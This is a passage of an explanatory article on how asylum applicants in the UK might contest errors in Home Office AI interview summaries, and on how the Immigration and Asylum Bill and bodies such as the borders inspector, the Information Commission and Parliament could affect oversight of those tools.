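A lawyer would routinely compare the refusal letter with the transcript and would probably notice that the date is wrong and the beating is missing. The applicant might notice the wrong date herself. But both documents are in English, and she may assume that the official considered the beating and left it out as unimportant.

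She would also have to find out about the tools, write the data request and explain the result to a judge while meeting the appeal deadlines. Right to Remain's *What we know so far about the new 24-week timetable* reports that many people the charity works with appeal without a lawyer.

Those deadlines recently became tighter. Since 12 August 2026 the tribunal has had a 24-week target for new appeals by certain groups, compared with an average wait of 67 weeks, according to the government's announcement, *Asylum appeals target launched for faster removals* (2026). GMIAU's *The new 24-week timeframe for certain immigration and asylum appeals* (2026) explains that the target covers people in asylum accommodation, but the tribunal can take longer if 24 weeks isn't reasonably possible.

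If the applicant appealed just before Christmas, she could expect a decision by early June 2027. That would spare her many months of waiting and should leave enough time to get the summary, even if the Home Office took the full three months. But ILPA (2026), the immigration lawyers' professional association, warns that people without representation will struggle to gather their evidence in time. It says they already make up a growing share of those appealing.

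Judges try to help people who represent themselves, and they also have the transcript, so a careful judge may notice that the letter ignores the beating. But the applicant is then depending on the judge to find a mistake that a lawyer should have pointed out for her.

### When would judicial review help?

In a judicial review, a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether the applicant is a refugee. If the applicant wins, the judge can cancel the refusal and make the Home Office decide again. Judges usually refuse to hear cases from people who could have appealed, so judicial review mainly suits applicants whose claims the Home Office has certified as "clearly unfounded", or people challenging the policy of not telling applicants about the use of AI.

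The main advantage of judicial review is disclosure. The Home Office would owe the court a duty of candour, so it would have to explain what it did and reveal relevant facts even if they hurt its case. That could lead to the release of the summary and perhaps the prompt, neither of which FOI requests have produced. But legal costs are a serious risk for an applicant without legal aid.

The department could also settle by offering to reconsider her claim. She would get a new decision, but no judge would rule on the policy, just as no judge ruled on the visa streaming tool.

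Open Rights Group said in March that its legal opinion "opens the way to legal challenges by asylum applicants". Emily Soothill was one of the lawyers on a panel in Parliament that year, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. She has represented asylum seekers in challenges to the use of Napier Barracks and the Bibby Stockholm barge as accommodation. Her presence suggests that experienced claimant lawyers are interested, but doesn't mean a case is coming. Open Rights Group announces no legal action on the web page for its October report.

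The people with the strongest claims don't know they have them, which is a problem for anyone planning a case. A law firm with many asylum clients could get around this by requesting the summary for every client refused since the tool's launch and comparing each summary with the transcript.

### How would the Immigration and Asylum Bill change appeals?

The government wants to move asylum appeals from the First-tier Tribunal to a new body, the Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. It published the Immigration and Asylum Bill on 30 June 2026. The Commons sent the Bill to the Lords on 18 November (Home Office, *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2026). It was still there on 27 November, when Parliament last updated the bill page (UK Parliament, *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, 2026).

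Adjudicators would replace the judges who now hear these appeals. Senior adjudicators would need at least two years' legal practice or suitable experience in law-related work. In *What is Next for the Immigration Tribunal?*, the immigration barrister Dingley notes that the more junior "executive adjudicators" would need no legal qualification. Dingley calls putting lay people in charge of such complicated law "a recipe for disaster".

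For the woman with the leaflets, the effect would depend on the error. An adjudicator without a law degree could spot a discrepancy between "March" and "May", but would need more legal knowledge to assess an argument that the Home Office acted unfairly by relying on a summary the woman had never seen.

She could still appeal the new authority's decision to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law. But under clause 1(8) of the *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, nobody could use judicial review to challenge an authority decision that is open to such an appeal. This restriction covers only the authority's decisions, so it wouldn't stop someone from challenging the Home Office's secrecy about the AI tools.

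UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026) records opposing proposals from MPs to change the clause. Siân Berry of the Green Party proposed removing the limit on judicial review, while the Conservative Chris Philp proposed ending appeals to the Upper Tribunal. The version of the bill sent to the Lords contains neither change.

#### Is the new authority a good idea?

The first argument for the authority is that it could reduce delays. A minister told the Lords in June that more than 151,000 appeals were outstanding, according to Westminster Brief's *Immigration and Asylum*. The government's impact assessment, *Immigration and Asylum Bill IA*, says the authority will be fair, fast and better able to cope with pressure, with trained adjudicators who make fully independent decisions. Faster appeals would help someone whose refusal rests on a wrong date, because she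 could wait months less for a decision.

Critics doubt that the authority would be independent enough. The home secretary, whose department is the other party in every asylum appeal, would appoint the authority's chair and first chief executive, and the chief executive would appoint adjudicators. The Bill requires ministers to uphold the authority's independence and bans them from using special access to influence particular decisions. This is useful, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest in the appointments. Berry proposed that the Judicial Appointments Commission make them instead.

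In *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), the law reform charity JUSTICE objects that abolishing the tribunal would remove independent oversight of the Home Office and make the backlog worse. EIN's *Amnesty UK warns Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny* reports a similar warning. Some judicial scrutiny would remain, because the Upper Tribunal would still hear appeals on points of law. But judges would no longer decide the basic facts of a claim, such as whether police beat the applicant, and an AI summary can get those facts wrong.

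Public Law Project's *Immigration and Asylum Bill parliamentary briefing* (2026) says there is no evidence that the Bill would save money or end the backlog. Dingley argues that poor Home Office decisions helped create the backlog and that less qualified adjudicators would move the bottleneck to the Upper Tribunal. A faster appeals body would also not stop faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers.

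#### Would applicants have less time to find an error?

A government amendment in the UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill, As Amended (Amendment Paper)* (2026) would let the Home Office warn someone of their removal while their appeal was still open, at least five working days before their appeal rights ended. If they lost, the department could remove them at any time in the next six months, after giving them the departure details. The Lords version of the Bill has a clause on the same subject.

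An applicant who received her AI summary only after losing her case could send it to the Home Office as new evidence. She would need to show that it gave her a realistic prospect of success, and she might have very little time before her removal flight.

JUSTICE also fears that the Bill's "claim notices" would create a fast track for people in detention, like one the Court of Appeal found unfair. If a detained applicant's appeal took only a few weeks, the tribunal or its replacement could decide it before the deadline for answering her data request.

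Dingley says the authority should start hearing appeals by the end of 2027. The imaginary applicant's case would finish in the existing tribunal if it met the 24-week target. If it took the 67-week average, it would last until about April 2028, and it is unclear which body would decide it.

### Who can force the Home Office to act?

An individual appeal can't show how often the tools cause errors. Several public bodies could investigate more widely, but their powers differ a lot:

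| Body | What it can compel | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief inspector of borders and immigration | Very little: the inspector makes recommendations | Order the Home Office to suspend a tool |
| Information Commission, on FOI | Disclosure of information that no exemption protects | Make the department create records it doesn't hold |
| Information Commission, on data protection | Documents, an audit, and changes to how the department uses personal data | Overturn an asylum refusal |
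| Parliamentary ombudsman | Evidence about poor administration | Force the department to accept its recommendations |
| Commons select committee | Most witnesses and documents | Formally summon a minister or change a decision |

#### The chief inspector

The inspector is choosing subjects for 2027. Bot Mutiny reports that Sara Alsherif of ORG told WIRED the inspector had asked the group for more information about the tools. The inspectorate said it was aware of concerns about AI and pointed to its earlier finding on one tool's reliability, but it would not confirm which topics it was considering until it published its annual priorities.

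Although that is a sign of interest rather than an investigation, it puts ORG in a better position than its October report suggests. ORG asked the Home Office to request an inspection, but the inspector can start one without being asked.

Inspectors already examine case files, so they could compare summaries with transcripts and decisions. The UK Borders Act 2007 doesn't allow the inspector to investigate individual complaints unless the home secretary asks, but inspectors can use individual cases to study a general problem. The inspector reports to the home secretary, who must lay the reports before Parliament. The Home Office can reject the recommendations, but it must do so publicly.

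#### The Information Commission

ORG and the Public Law Project have sent their findings to the Information Commission. According to Bot Mutiny's account of WIRED's reporting, the regulator is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell ORG how staff use the tools and what training they received.

As described, this investigation is about access to information. It could end with an order to publish the training materials without any finding on whether the summaries are accurate or whether applicants should know about them.

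The regulator has already sided with the Home Office once, in June 2026, over the pilot evaluation. The ICO, as it was then called, accepted both confidentiality and an exemption for information about forming government policy. The policy exemption doesn't fit a training manual for tools already in use very well. But the Home Office has also refused several of ORG's requests because of cost, and if the regulator accepts that reason, ORG may have to ask for less information.

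A 2025 decision is more encouraging for ORG. The Department for Work and Pensions had refused to disclose a list of AI tools it planned to add to the public register, citing an exemption for information it intends to publish later. ICO (2025) gave the department 30 days to disclose the tools it hadn't already published. If a department ignores such an order, the regulator can go to the High Court, which may treat the failure to comply as contempt. The Home Office says it is still completing its own register entries, but the decision suggests it may not be able to refuse a request for the names of its tools just by promising to publish them eventually.

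Either side can appeal against a decision by the regulator. In April 2026 the First-tier Tribunal (2026) partly allowed an appeal by Edward Williams, who had asked the Home Office about reports by its Extremism Analysis Unit. Williams represented himself against the department's barrister and won on the titles of 26 reports. The case did not concern asylum, but it shows that a requester who loses before the regulator can still partly succeed on appeal.

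The Commission's data protection powers would matter more to applicants. It could order the Home Office to correct faulty summaries or to tell people about the tool. In 2024 it served an enforcement notice on the department over its GPS tagging of migrants. To use those powers here, it would have to examine the summaries themselves as well as the refused information request.

#### Parliament

A select committee could get further than MPs have with written questions, because it could question officials in person and ask for the prompt, the training materials and the sampling results. Soothill spoke on a panel that the Liberal Democrat MP Paul Kohler hosted in a parliamentary building, but it was a public event with no power to demand evidence.

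None of the Bill's 66 clauses has AI in its heading. While the Bill is in the Lords, a peer could also propose a clause requiring the Home Office to tell applicants when it uses AI on their claims and to send them any summary of their interview. Applicants would then have the summary before they had to decide whether to appeal.
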